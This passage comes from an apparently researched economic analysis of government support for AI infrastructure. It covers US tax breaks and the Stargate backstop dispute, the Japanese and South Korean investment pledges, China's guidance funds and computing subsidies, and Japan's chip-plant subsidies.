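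A company that buys $10 billion of servers every year replaces each old deferral with a new one, so cumulative tax receipts stay about $3.8 billion lower until the purchases stop. A company without profits has no tax to reduce and must save the deduction for later. OpenAI has never made an annual profit, so the deduction is more useful to profitable companies that own equipment and lease it out.

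If all of Stargate's $500 billion qualified, the tax forgone would be $7 billion. Buildings generally don't qualify, so the real figure would be lower.

### State sales taxes

States give up more on each server than the federal government does. Losing a state tax exemption could add 7 percent or more to equipment costs, according to TechRadar's *A torrent of states are repealing data center tax exemptions* (2026). At 7 percent, a state forgoes $700 million on $10 billion of servers, which is five times the federal tax forgone, and the state doesn't recover it.

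Several states badly underestimated what their exemptions would cost. The figures for Virginia and Texas come from Bloomberg Government. Those for Georgia come from AutoInformed's summary of a report by Good Jobs First, a group that campaigns against the exemptions.

| State | Revenue lost | Earlier projection |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025 | About $100 million |
| Texas | Over $1 billion in fiscal 2025 | $130 million |
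| Georgia | $2.5 billion in fiscal 2026 (estimate) | About $330 million |
| Ohio | $1.6 billion | $136 million |

Virginia, Texas and Georgia together forgo about $5.1 billion a year in tax revenue through data center tax breaks, nearly twice what the federal government obligates annually through contracts that mention AI. Georgia's local governments expect to lose another $1.1 billion in 2026. The national total must be higher, but 14 states don't disclose their losses, according to States Newsroom's *Many states don’t report losses from data center tax breaks, study says* (2026). Illinois stopped publishing its annual figure in fiscal 2023, according to Fortune (2026), while the number of exempt projects was still rising.

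Whether these losses are subsidies is disputed. National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies Data Center Equipment Tax Exemptions* (2026) argues that data centers get ordinary treatment, because states almost always exempt business equipment from sales tax. This is a good reply to the charge of favoritism, and taxing a company's equipment and then its product taxes the same activity twice. The argument matters less for a count of state support, because states lose the revenue either way. A more serious problem is that the totals include data centers unrelated to AI and assume companies would have built just as much without the exemption.

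States have begun to scale back their data center exemptions. Ohio's governor suspended new exemptions in June 2026, and Illinois and Arizona paused theirs soon afterwards. Virginia's legislature ended its regular session without a budget because it couldn't agree on what to do with the state's exemptions.

### The backstop dispute

In early November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the US government could "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen", according to The Edge Singapore. A federal guarantee would have let OpenAI and its partners borrow more cheaply.

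David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said on November 6, 2025, that "there will be no federal bailout for AI." He argued that the country has at least five major developers of frontier models, so others could replace one that failed. Administration officials repeated the next day that a federal backstop was not under consideration, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

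OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers. But OpenAI had recently asked the administration to make data centers eligible for manufacturing incentives (Tom's Hardware, 2025). If that had meant the 35 percent chip credit, the credit on Stargate's $500 billion could have cost taxpayers up to $175 billion, far more than a guarantee probably would have. Senator Elizabeth Warren treated the requests as a single campaign to shift risk to taxpayers in a letter released by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). She wrote again in January that OpenAI seemed to be "privatizing profits" while seeking ways to have the public cover possible losses (Senator Warren's office, 2026).

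Trump's July 2025 order on data centers also told the Commerce Department to start an initiative to support large projects financially, and listed loans, guarantees and grants among the options. Sacks's statement didn't cancel that instruction, because the government can refuse to rescue a failing company and still lend to a healthy one.

OpenAI's biggest lease since then relies on a private guarantor, Nvidia, which is supporting the credit for the first 4.25 gigawatts in Ohio. If OpenAI drops the lease and SB Energy has to sell the site at a loss, Nvidia has reportedly agreed to cover the shortfall up to $105 billion (Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* explains that this is a contingent guarantee of the site's value, not a commitment to spend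 $105 billion on building it. SB Energy told the Permitting Council in its filing, *Portsmouth Data Center*, that it expected no federal financing for the data center itself.

### Japanese and South Korean money

The government backing for the Ohio power plants comes from Japan. In July 2025 Japan pledged to invest $550 billion in the United States in return for a 15 percent tariff on its exports. Two state bodies carry most of the public risk. The Japan Bank for International Cooperation (JBIC) lends directly, and Nippon Export and Investment Insurance guarantees loans by commercial banks.

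Spread over three years, the $550 billion pledge would be 0.6 percent of US GDP a year, a larger share than the Manhattan Project's. By the end of September 2026, the US and Japanese governments had announced seven projects worth up to about $130 billion, and lenders had committed $11.0 billion to five of them (春夏冬 (2026), in *対米投資のJBIC事業規模10兆円、財務省が圧縮を論点に 融資承諾は見込み総額の約8.4％*, drawing on Japanese finance ministry papers). These loans equal 2 percent of the pledge, and JBIC's part of them is $3.7 billion.

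| Project | Loans committed |
|---|---|
| Gas power in Ohio | $5.92 billion |
| Gas power in Pennsylvania | $2.40 billion |
| Gas power in Texas | $2.21 billion |
| Crude oil export facilities | $0.42 billion |
| Synthetic diamonds | $0.02 billion |
| Small nuclear reactors in Tennessee and Alabama | None yet |
| Chip manufacturing in New York | None yet |

The Ohio plants have the clearest link to AI because OpenAI's campus needs much of their power. They would generate up to 9.2 gigawatts and cost $33 billion, according to Power Magazine's *SB Energy Tapped for Proposed 9.2‑GW Ohio Gas Power Plant*. About 1 percent of Japan's pledge has gone to AI's power supply if only Ohio counts, or 1.9 percent if all three gas projects do. SB Energy may not have received the money, since the government funding agreement for its plants was still unsigned in early December, according to Cape Fear Advisors'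 *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (2026). The two accounts are compatible if the Japanese loans go first to a separate company for each project, as FX168's *美日传大消息！路透：摩根大通等银行拟助力日本5500亿美元对美投资融资* (2026) describes.

Dollars are one bottleneck for the Japanese investment because Japanese banks raise most of their money in yen and find long-term dollar funding expensive, even with a state guarantee. JBIC therefore brought in Citibank and JPMorgan Chase to supply part of the Pennsylvania and Texas loans, as Jiji Press' *JBIC, 2 American Banks to Lend 4.6 B. Dollars for U.S. Projects* (2026) reported in August.

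The finance ministry has noticed the gap between plans and loans. It is questioning JBIC's request for about ¥10 trillion ($65 billion) of US business in the next fiscal year, and has asked the bank to justify the public capital it wants as a buffer against losses. Japan has good reason to be careful, because its lenders carry most of the financial risk. The two countries split the proceeds equally until Japan recovers its principal and interest, and then the United States takes 90 percent.

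AI's share of Japan's $550 billion pact could grow, since Japan's trade minister expected AI and chips to weigh heavily in the next group of projects (Stan (2026), in *Japan says progress made on $550B pact*). The share for electricity could also grow. *日本豪擲5500億美元投資美國 核能建設獲2000億鉅資* (方, 2026) lists up to $327 billion for energy, including $200 billion for nuclear power.

South Korea's $350 billion pledge is designed to be spent more slowly. It consists of $150 billion for shipbuilding and $200 billion in cash investment, which Seoul can limit to $20 billion a year. In January 2026 Trump threatened to raise tariffs because South Korea had not kept its promises, then withdrew the threat. In September the Taiwanese outlet SUN MEDIA reported that Seoul would put more than $100 billion into American nuclear power, partly to support AI. At $20 billion a year, that would take at least five years,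 even if all the cash went to nuclear power.

Both pledges belong in the broad count, under the country that pays. The middle count includes only about $0.5 billion for the Ohio loans, valued at 8 percent.

### Is Stargate a state project?

Shareholders and lenders pay for the data centers, and OpenAI will pay rent with money from its customers and investors. Governments have reduced the cost through tax breaks and, in Ohio, cheap credit for power. This is the best argument for calling the spending public money, but the support is small compared with the cost of the equipment. The Ohio site alone is due to hold hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips.

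Under the contracts, any losses would fall on the companies, their lenders and Nvidia, along with Japan's state lenders for the power plants. Warren's concern is that the government might step in anyway, despite what Sacks said in 2025, if a collapse at OpenAI threatened the banks or the stock market. A 5 percent chance of the Treasury taking over Nvidia's full $105 billion exposure would have an expected cost of about $5 billion. But nobody can measure the real probability, and a count of commitments shouldn't include a guarantee that no government has given.

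**Who directs the work?** The government's strongest claim to directing the work is its influence over land and electricity. It provides part of the Ohio site and gave the Japanese government a list of candidate projects, and SB Energy's filing describes the money for the gas plants as an award from the Commerce Department. The Energy Department calls the site a public-private partnership, according to Newsday (2026). But the government has no say in what OpenAI trains there, and no official had to approve the companies' decision to change how the project was organized. SoftBank, Oracle and OpenAI argued for months about who would control the data centers, then dropped the joint venture that Trump had announced.

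The original plan gives OpenAI exclusive use of Stargate's data centers, Data Center Dynamics reported in January 2025. The founders also promised a "strategic capability" for national security, which could mean that the military would benefit from OpenAI's models. The military can already buy access to those models like other customers, under a contract worth at most $200 million. Stargate reserves a very large number of chips for one company, unlike a national project in Berg and Ho's sense, which would pool chips from several.

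The $500 billion therefore stays out of all three counts, apart from whatever MGX contributes as a Gulf state investor.

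## China's chip funds, AI funds and local computing subsidies

The US government supports chipmaking mainly through grants and tax credits, while China's central and local governments more often buy shares in companies. *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) describes the state as the country's largest technology investor. Much of this money goes through government guidance funds. Their announced capital is very large, but the state pays it in over many years, and the same money can be counted in several funds.

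### How a guidance fund works

A guidance fund's registered capital is the amount its shareholders have promised to put in, which they pay in installments, often as the fund finds investments. The largest chip fund, Big Fund III, has registered capital of 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion). China's four largest state banks each promised 21.5 billion yuan and have up to ten years to pay (Liu and Ma, 2024, *Six banks to invest in big way in IC fund*). If all the shareholders paid evenly over ten years, the fund would receive $4.8 billion a year, or 0.025 percent of China's GDP. Treating the full amount as one year's spending would give 0.25 percent.

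News reports sometimes describe promised capital as paid. The Star's *China sets up third fund with US$47.5bil to boost semiconductor sector* (2024) gave the finance ministry's "paid-in" capital as 60 billion yuan three days after the fund was founded. That equals the ministry's entire 17.44 percent share, so the figure is probably the amount the ministry had promised.

Leia Wang, in *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, explains that national funds usually invest in regional funds rather than choosing companies themselves. The regional funds then invest in smaller sub-funds, which private venture capitalists often run. Big Fund III, for example, is the main investor in SDIC Jixin, which has 71 billion yuan of capital, according to DQ India's *China’s Big Fund Phase III invests in lithographic material related company*. Adding the two funds' capital together would count most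 of that 71 billion yuan twice. With three levels of funds, the same yuan could be counted three times before any company receives it.

Each level is supposed to attract outside investors, and officials often publicize the resulting multiplier. In January 2026 Shanghai selected 17 sub-funds for chips, AI and biomedicine. The Shanghai government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026) reports that 4.71 billion yuan would support funds with a combined size of 22.89 billion, a multiplier of 4.9. But the other investors may also be state-owned. Wang reports that state-owned capital supplied 82 percent of new money for Chinese venture funds in 2024. If the state's share was the same in these sub-funds, private investors provided only about 4.1 billion yuan, or 0.2 yuan per yuan of state money.

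Some evidence suggests that private investors follow the government. Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* summarizes a study that traced government venture investments from 2000 to 2023. Of the 4,115 AI firms that received both state and private venture money, 71 percent got the state money first. Private investors may have treated state money as a sign that a firm had official support. But government funds may simply invest earlier, in which case some of these firms would have found private money anyway.

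Many funds never reach their planned size. Excluding infrastructure partnerships, Wang counts 6.44 trillion yuan committed to guidance funds by the end of 2024, against a target of 10.39 trillion. Even money that a fund has raised may not reach companies quickly. In Pudong, a district of Shanghai, funds of all kinds had a registered size of 2.3 trillion yuan at the end of 2025 but had invested only 34.4 billion yuan in the previous three years, according to the Shanghai government's *Pudong registered funds exceed 2 trillion yuan* (2026). Those figures include private funds and industries unrelated to AI, so they don't measure the pace of state investment, but they show that registered capital is a poor guide to annual spending.

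The shares that these funds buy can also resemble loans. Wang writes that more than 80 percent of Chinese venture and private equity deals contain a redemption clause, which requires a company to buy back the investor's shares with interest if it misses a target, such as a deadline for listing on a stock exchange. Founders are personally liable in about two thirds of cases. These terms protect investors against some losses, but a company that has run out of money can't buy back many shares.

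### The national funds

Five national funds matter most for AI and chips. The amounts and most of the dates in the table come from Wang.

| Fund | Start | Capital | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Fund I | 2014 | 138.7 billion yuan ($21.8 billion) | 75 projects at 23 companies, now selling its shares |
| Big Fund II | 2019 | 204 billion yuan ($29 billion) | Chip plants and their suppliers, both buying and selling |
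| Big Fund III | May 2024 | 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) | Equipment, materials, packaging and AI chips |
| National AI fund | January 2025 | 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) | An undisclosed number of AI projects |
| National venture capital guidance fund | Late 2025 | 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) | More than 25 deals, including AI, chips and drugs |

Big Fund III has 19 shareholders. TechNode (2024) lists the finance ministry's stake, worth 60 billion yuan, and a 10.47 percent stake, worth 36 billion, held by an arm of China Development Bank, a state lender. Six state-owned commercial banks promised another 114 billion, which leaves 134 billion to come from the other eleven shareholders. These include investment firms that belong to the Beijing and Shenzhen governments, according to The Standard.

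The fund has disclosed little about how much it has spent. TrendForce's *China's Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026) describes three lines of investment: advanced packaging, equipment and materials, and AI chips. It gives prices for only two deals, of 300 million and 450 million yuan, which together equal 0.2 percent of the fund's registered capital. The fund has spent more than this, since it has also bought stakes in at least three companies that design AI chips or the networking chips that connect them.

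The older funds are recovering some of their money by selling shares. Caixin's *China’s ‘Big Fund’ Trims Chip Stakes as Early Investments Mature* (2026) reported a series of these sales in early 2026. Equity stakes have an advantage over American grants because the state can reinvest the proceeds without a new appropriation. The sales also make the program's net cost lower than the total of its three rounds, by an amount that depends on the sale prices.

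The national AI fund is even less transparent. A ministry official said on October 19, 2026 that it had invested in a group of good projects, but Sina's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026) noted that he did not identify the companies or disclose the amounts. The English version of Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026) says the fund backs model developers. Some of the AI fund's capital came from Big Fund III, so the two funds' totals overlap.

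State investors also helped fund DeepSeek, a leading Chinese model developer, when it raised nearly $16 billion in October 2026, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. Large technology companies joined the round, so only part of the money came from the state.

The state is contributing 100 billion yuan to the national venture capital guidance fund. The 1 trillion yuan often given as the fund's size is the amount of regional and private money that officials hope to attract over its life. The fund works through three regional funds, for the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and the Pearl River Delta. China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms* (2025) puts each at more than 50 billion yuan, while Wang gives registered capital of roughly 30 to 47 billion. The China Daily figure may be a target.

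### Banks and insurers

State banks support technology as shareholders in Big Fund III and as lenders. At the end of 2024, banks had 3.27 trillion yuan in outstanding loans to small and medium-sized technology firms, 21 percent more than a year earlier, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance*. The loans equal about 2.4 percent of GDP, three times the Apollo program's peak share. But they cover all kinds of technology, they were made over several years, and borrowers should repay most of them. They don't belong in any of the three counts unless the banks publish how much went to AI.

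Insurers have also become involved in chip funds. In July 2026 the state insurer China Life planned to put 4.999 billion yuan into a new 5 billion yuan chip fund, leaving almost nothing for outside investors to contribute (Li, 2026, *China Life commits US$700M to semiconductor fund under Beijing's patient capital strategy*). China Life's policyholders share the risk with the state, since insurers pay claims out of their investments.

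### Vouchers, cheap power and city funds

Much of the support for users of computing comes from cities and provinces. Many cities issue computing vouchers. A start-up applies to the city for a voucher, rents computing power from an approved data center, and pays only part of the bill. The data center then claims the rest from the city. With a 30 percent voucher, for example, the start-up pays 700,000 yuan of a 1 million yuan bill and the city pays 300,000. A city's announced voucher budget is a maximum, because the city pays only for vouchers that are used.

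Unlike construction subsidies, vouchers can bring customers to data centers that already exist. They can also steer customers toward local providers or Chinese chips if the city approves only data centers run by those providers or equipped with those chips.

Some provinces also offer cheaper electricity to data centers that run on Chinese chips, which generally need more power for the same work. If a data center needs 50 percent more electricity than it would with Nvidia's chips, a one-third discount makes its power bill the same.

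Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) puts the price of renewable electricity in Inner Mongolia at about 0.35 yuan (5 cents) per kilowatt-hour. A data center that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours, which would cost 307 million yuan at that price. Halving the bill would cost the province or its power company 153 million yuan, or about $22 million. A data center of that size would cost $3.8 billion to build at the American cost of $38 billion a gigawatt. The discount would be worth about 0.6 percent of that each year, which makes Chinese chips more attractive but pays for very few of them.

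City funds involve larger sums. Shenzhen has set up a 10 billion yuan fund for AI and robotics. Shanghai's third chip fund recently raised its registered capital from 500 million to 6 billion yuan, according to DQ India's *Shanghai IC Fund III reportedly expands 11-fold to RMB 6bn*. Two state-backed investors promised most of the increase, with 4.5 billion yuan from a city chip fund and 500 million from Pudong's venture capital company. A tally that included both Shanghai funds would count the 4.5 billion twice.

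### New plans in 2026

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, prioritizes self-reliance in chips and computing power and the spread of AI throughout the economy, according to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026). A more detailed plan for electronics manufacturing followed in September. Its top priority is progress at every stage of chip production, and it sets revenue targets for the industry, according to People's Daily Online's *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026). These targets commit companies to growth but do not require the government to spend any particular sum.

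The largest planned sum of the year was for data centers. In June, Bloomberg reported that officials were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national computing network. Constantin (2026) writes in *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* that at least 80 percent of the technology would be Chinese. State telecom companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom could run most of the sites, and the network would be connected by 2028, according to PCWPlus' *Kína brutális pénzt öntene az AI-adatközpontokba, de a chipek keresztbe tehetnek*.

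Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that officials had already mentioned 2 trillion yuan in January 2025, then as a projection of the total investment, including private money, that the build-out would bring about. The plan was still in progress in August 2026, according to Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*.

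If the plan goes ahead at an even pace, it will cost about $59 billion a year, or 0.31 percent of GDP. That is more than three quarters of the Manhattan Project's share of GDP, and close to the upper estimate for the Chinese zone in AI 2027. For now it belongs only in the broad count, because the government hasn't published a budget or said how much the telecom companies would pay from their own revenue. Chip supply may also limit the plan more than money does. James (2026) warns in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* that Chinese factories may not make enough chips to meet the 2028 date.

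A July commentary in Caixin (2026) argued that China should mobilize state funds and bank credit for computing centers, even if some projects turn out to be redundant, because it lacks a stock market willing to overpay for AI. This is mobilization in the sense of the takeoff scenarios, and the argument implies that the author thought existing spending fell well short.

### Why estimates of state spending differ

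Bank of America expected Chinese capital expenditure on AI to reach 600 to 700 billion yuan in 2025, with up to 400 billion ($56 billion) from the government, according to Fintech News Hong Kong. If the government had spent the full 400 billion, it would have paid for 57 to 67 percent of the total.

Other estimates suggest a smaller government share. UBS Securities put capital expenditure by the leading internet companies alone at about 400 billion yuan (Liu, 2025, *China's Tech Giants Keep AI Spending in Check, Making Bubble Unlikely*). By Bank of America's figures, all private companies together would have spent at most 300 billion if the state spent the full 400 billion. Some of the internet companies' spending was not on AI, which could explain the difference.

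How analysts classify state-owned companies could matter even more. Researchers led by Zhang Yu of Renmin University expected the technology giants and the three big telecom operators to invest 490 billion yuan in AI in 2025. They counted the operators as companies, although the state controls all three. If the 90 billion yuan difference from the UBS figure is roughly what the operators spent, and no other state money went into AI, the state's share was 18 percent. Counting grants, local funds and state firms can therefore give a share three times as high as counting only the telecom operators.

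These companies are also large investors themselves. China Mobile planned to spend 136.6 billion yuan ($19.7 billion) in 2026, and one of the three operators is putting more than 35 percent of its budget into computing, according to Yicai's *China’s Big Three Telcos Shift Spending Focus to Computing Power*. If China Mobile did the same, it would spend about $6.9 billion on computing, not far below the full capital of the national AI fund. The operators fund this mostly from customer revenue, as ordinary businesses do, so their investment fits the broad count better than the middle one.

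The study summarized by Stanford SCCEI finds that government venture funds invested $912 billion, of which 23 percent, or $210 billion, went to AI-related firms. Spread over the decade in which most of the investment took place, this is about $21 billion a year. That estimate may be too high, because the study classes 1.4 million firms as AI-related. The $912 billion may also include money that the funds had raised but not yet invested, since it is very close to the $895 billion that Wang describes as committed, and both figures use data from the research company Zero2IPO.

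| Measure | Per year | Share of China's GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Three newest national funds, AI part | $3.8 billion | 0.02% |
| Government venture funds, AI-related part | $21 billion | 0.11% |
| Bank of America's maximum for the government, 2025 | $56 billion | 0.29% |
| Draft national computing network | $59 billion | 0.31% |

The rows overlap, so they shouldn't be added. The first spreads Big Fund III and the AI fund over ten years and the venture fund over twenty. It counts 23 percent of the venture fund as AI and 59 percent of Big Fund III, the same share as for American chip grants. This follows the rules of the middle count but omits spending by cities and provinces. The second row includes that spending but defines AI very loosely. The middle count for China is therefore probably between $4 billion and $21 billion a year, plus whatever chipmakers receive in tax breaks and direct subsidies.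 The top of that range would be a little over a quarter of the Manhattan Project's share. None of the four measures separates out AI contracts and research awards, so they can't be used to estimate the narrow count.

China probably spends more public money on AI than the United States. Recorded Future concluded this in early 2025, though it also found that American private investment was far larger. But the state's share of Chinese AI investment is probably falling. Bamboo Works cites an estimate by the investment firm Capital Group that capital expenditure by major Chinese technology companies will rise from $57 billion in 2025 to $118 billion in 2026. If government spending stayed at $56 billion, the top of Bank of America's estimate, its share of the combined total would fall from about half to about a third.

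Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent 131.9 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures in Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*. That is more than twice the national AI fund's entire capital.

### Idle data centers and working factories

Chinese state investment has produced a lot of waste. Wang writes that companies and local governments proposed more than 500 data center projects in 2023 and 2024, and that many of the finished ones stood idle or ran at 20 to 30 percent of capacity. Developers have since scrapped more than 100 projects. JPMorganChase cites a March 2025 estimate that as much as 80 percent of China's data center capacity may be unused, which is compatible with Wang's figure of 20 percent utilization at the low end. Both figures describe the first wave of construction, so neither is good evidence about utilization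 in late 2026.

Developers duplicated work in software too. China had at least 130 large language models by mid-2023, and Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, called the contest among them a significant waste of computing power. About 80,000 Chinese AI companies have closed in the past two years.

Beginning in July 2022, investigators pursued corruption cases against several Big Fund executives, including former general manager Ding Wenwu and Lu Jun, who had run the company that managed the fund. China Policy's *the Chip Big Fund is systematically divesting semiconductor holdings* says they were still awaiting trial and that Big Fund III has been more cautious. That caution may partly explain why Big Fund III has disclosed so few large deals.

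Yet the funds helped build China's chip industry. The first two invested in SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, and together own about 23 percent of YMTC, a major memory producer. Big Fund II also holds almost 9 percent of CXMT, which makes the type of memory that AI servers use. In June 2026 the Big Fund became SMIC's third-largest shareholder (Cao 2026, *China's Big Fund becomes SMIC's third-largest shareholder after record buyout*).

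The Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026) reports that China's chip exports rose 72.6 percent in the first two months of 2026, to $43.3 billion. This is limited evidence of success because most of the increase came from higher prices, which rose 52 percent, while volume rose only 13 percent. The total also includes many simple chips unrelated to AI.

Wang argues that the waste is part of how the system works. Too many companies enter a favored industry, prices collapse, most companies fail, and the survivors' prices are low enough to compete abroad. In electric cars, for example, about 500 ventures appeared between 2015 and 2019, and roughly 400 later closed. In 2025, BYD sold 38 percent more battery-electric cars than Tesla. Chinese AI models have followed a similar path, with a price war that cut the cost of using them by more than 90 percent.

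The comparison works less well for advanced chips. A new carmaker could buy the machines it needed, but export controls prevent Chinese chipmakers from buying extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the smallest circuits. SMIC and others can make advanced chips with older machines, but at higher cost and in smaller quantities. JPMorganChase's analysts think a Chinese lithography company will need at least a decade to threaten ASML, the Dutch firm that leads the market. More competition among chip designers won't remove that bottleneck, though Big Fund III's shift toward equipment and materials might eventually help.

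### Are the chips in one place?

China's AI computing capacity has grown about as fast as AI 2027 projected. Xinhua puts it at 2,185 EFLOPS (2.185 × 10²¹ operations per second) in June 2026, up 177 percent in a year. An Nvidia H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so this equals roughly 2.2 million H100s if the official figure uses the same numerical precision. Capacity grew by the equivalent of about 1.4 million H100s over the year, compared with 1.5 million in the scenario. China's total capacity is about a twelfth of the 27 million H100-equivalents that Berg and Ho estimated for a national project that took over most American AI hardware.

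But the scenario also has China send most of its new chips to a single project, and there is little sign of that. The government's national computing platform, which is connecting local platforms in 31 provinces and regions, is a marketplace where more than 200 providers sell computing services to over 10,000 business customers. It helps a small company in Shanghai rent spare chips in Inner Mongolia, but it doesn't give one laboratory control of them.

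The network is deliberately spread across eight hubs and ten clusters. The largest private companies also buy their own chips and compete with one another. Twenty of China's 30 leading private computing companies have a presence in Inner Mongolia, with combined investment of more than 200 billion yuan.

Local politics also works against concentration. Officials often require companies that accept their fund's money to invest in the local economy, and they change posts every three to five years, so they prefer projects that show results before they leave. An official in Hefei or Chengdu gains little from sending chips to a national laboratory elsewhere. The Stanford SCCEI brief finds that government venture funds are spread more evenly across the country than private ones, and that they invest more in poorer regions than those regions' share of AI firms would suggest. Spreading money this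 way may be good regional policy, but it is poorly suited to building one very large computing cluster.

The proposed 2 trillion yuan network could change this if a few state telecom companies run most of the new sites. Beijing appoints the heads of these companies, so it could order them to reserve capacity for one developer much more easily than it could take chips from Alibaba or Tencent. Even then, engineers would have to train a model across distant data centers or move the hardware, because a network that links many sites for ordinary customers is not built for a single training run.

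## Semiconductor subsidies in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

China can't easily make advanced AI chips, and most of the companies that can are based nearby. An AI accelerator combines a processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. According to METI, Japan's economy ministry, Taiwan's TSMC has 65.5 percent of the market for contract chipmaking. In the HBM market, South Korea's SK hynix has 57 percent and Samsung, also South Korean, has 8 percent, while the American company Micron has 35 percent.

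Semiconductor subsidies in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could increase the world's supply of AI chips, move production to places less exposed to a possible war over Taiwan, or help a country build its own AI. Many programs are meant to do more than one of these.

### Japan's 10 trillion yen plan

In November 2024 Japan's government announced a ¥10 trillion ($65 billion) plan to support chips and AI through fiscal 2030 (The Japan Times, 2024). That averages ¥1.4 trillion a year over the plan's seven years, or 0.21 percent of GDP, just over half the Manhattan Project's share. A larger figure of ¥50 trillion is also cited, but JST, Japan's science and technology agency, describes it as a target for public and private investment combined, so most of it would come from companies.

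The ¥10 trillion is a plan, and parliament still has to approve the money each year. METI lists about ¥3.3 trillion in the plan's first four budgets:

| Budget | Chips and AI |
|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024, extra budget | ¥1,463 billion |
| Fiscal 2025, regular budget | ¥333 billion |
| Fiscal 2025, extra budget | ¥253 billion |
| Fiscal 2026, regular budget | ¥1,218 billion |

Japan's budgeted support fell 18 percent, from ¥1.80 trillion for 2025 to ¥1.47 trillion for 2026, counting each year's regular budget together with the extra budget just before it. Verdict reported that 2026 support would be nearly four times the previous year's, which is true of the regular budgets alone, but Japan had put most of the earlier money in an extra budget.

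Japan's 2026 regular budget for chips and AI equals 0.18 percent of its GDP. The AI part is about ¥880 billion ($5.7 billion), or 0.13 percent of GDP, counting all of the AI model program and 59 percent of the chip money, the same share as for American grants. That is close to the yearly average for the AI part of US chip support, though Japan's economy is a seventh the size.

For 2027, METI has requested about ¥1.4 trillion for AI, chips and robots, according to Newsweek Japan's *経産省、ラピダスに財投からの追加出資と税制優遇措置を要求 量産開始視野に*.

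Japan's accounts make it hard to tell how much money has reached companies. METI records almost all of the ¥1.46 trillion in the 2024 extra budget as paid out, but the money went into funds at NEDO, a state agency for industrial research. NEDO's outline of the program, *特定半導体基金事業*, shows that the agency pays the factory subsidies only after companies have reported their results. The national budget can therefore record money as spent years before a chipmaker receives it.

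### Half the cost of a factory

Japan can pay up to half the cost of an advanced chip plant. The maximum subsidies below come from METI, which had approved seven projects by October 2025.

| Project | Product | Maximum subsidy | First shipments |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, first Kumamoto plant | Older logic chips | ¥476 billion | December 2024 |
| TSMC, second Kumamoto plant | Mid-range logic chips in the approved plan | ¥732 billion | Late 2027 in the approved plan |
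| Kioxia, two projects | Flash memory | ¥243 billion | 2023 and 2025 |
| Micron Hiroshima, two earlier projects | Ordinary working memory (DRAM) | ¥213 billion | 2023 and early 2026 |
| Micron Hiroshima, expansion | Next-generation DRAM, including HBM | ¥500 billion | Mid-2028 |

These promises add up to ¥2,164 billion of the ¥2,171 billion the fund has received, so another large plant would need new money from parliament.

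TSMC's first Kumamoto plant contributes little to AI. It makes chips with 12- to 28-nanometer processes, which suit cars and cameras. A smaller number means a newer process that fits more circuits on a chip, and the leading AI accelerators need processes several generations newer than the plant's. The plant does make Japan's own chip supply more secure.

The second plant could matter much more. TSMC started building it in October 2025 to make 6- and 12-nanometer chips. In February 2026 its chairman, C.C. Wei, proposed making 3-nanometer chips instead, citing the spread of generative AI. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi welcomed the idea, and the government began considering a change to the approved plan, according to METI (2026).

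A standard wafer has room for about 60 processors the size of Nvidia's H100. The original plan was for 48,000 wafers a month, so a tenth of them would yield about 3.5 million such processors a year before discarding defective ones. The real number would be lower, since a 3-nanometer line needs more equipment and may process fewer wafers. TSMC would also need enough high-bandwidth memory and packaging to turn the processors into finished accelerators. Even so, a modest share of one plant could supply more processors than the roughly 1.4 million H100-equivalents China's computing network added in the year to June 2026.

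### A test case in memory

Japan's clearest subsidy for AI hardware is its support for Micron's Hiroshima expansion. The company plans to spend ¥1.5 trillion ($9.6 billion) on a plant dedicated to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to TrendForce's *Micron to Build a New Memory Chip Plant in Japan* (2025). The government would cover up to a third of the cost. Hiroshima Prefecture's *マイクロン広島工場拡張起工式が開催されます* (2026) gives July 4, 2026 as the groundbreaking date.

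A shortage of HBM limits how many accelerators the world can build, so a new plant would help. Demand from data centers has exceeded the three suppliers' capacity and driven memory prices to record highs, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's *フィジカル・インテリジェント・システムの中核を担う半導体 戦略産業クラスター計画（広島県内地域）*.

It is less clear that the subsidy adds anything. High prices already give Micron a strong reason to expand, and its two rivals announced large new memory plants in South Korea in June 2026. Micron also has grants from the United States and Taiwan, so governments are partly bidding against one another for the same factories. TrendForce reports that Micron chose Hiroshima both to add capacity and to reduce geopolitical risk. The subsidy probably influenced where Micron built the plant more than whether it expanded. Shipments won't start until mid-2028, too late for a project that needs its chips in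 2027.

### Rapidus

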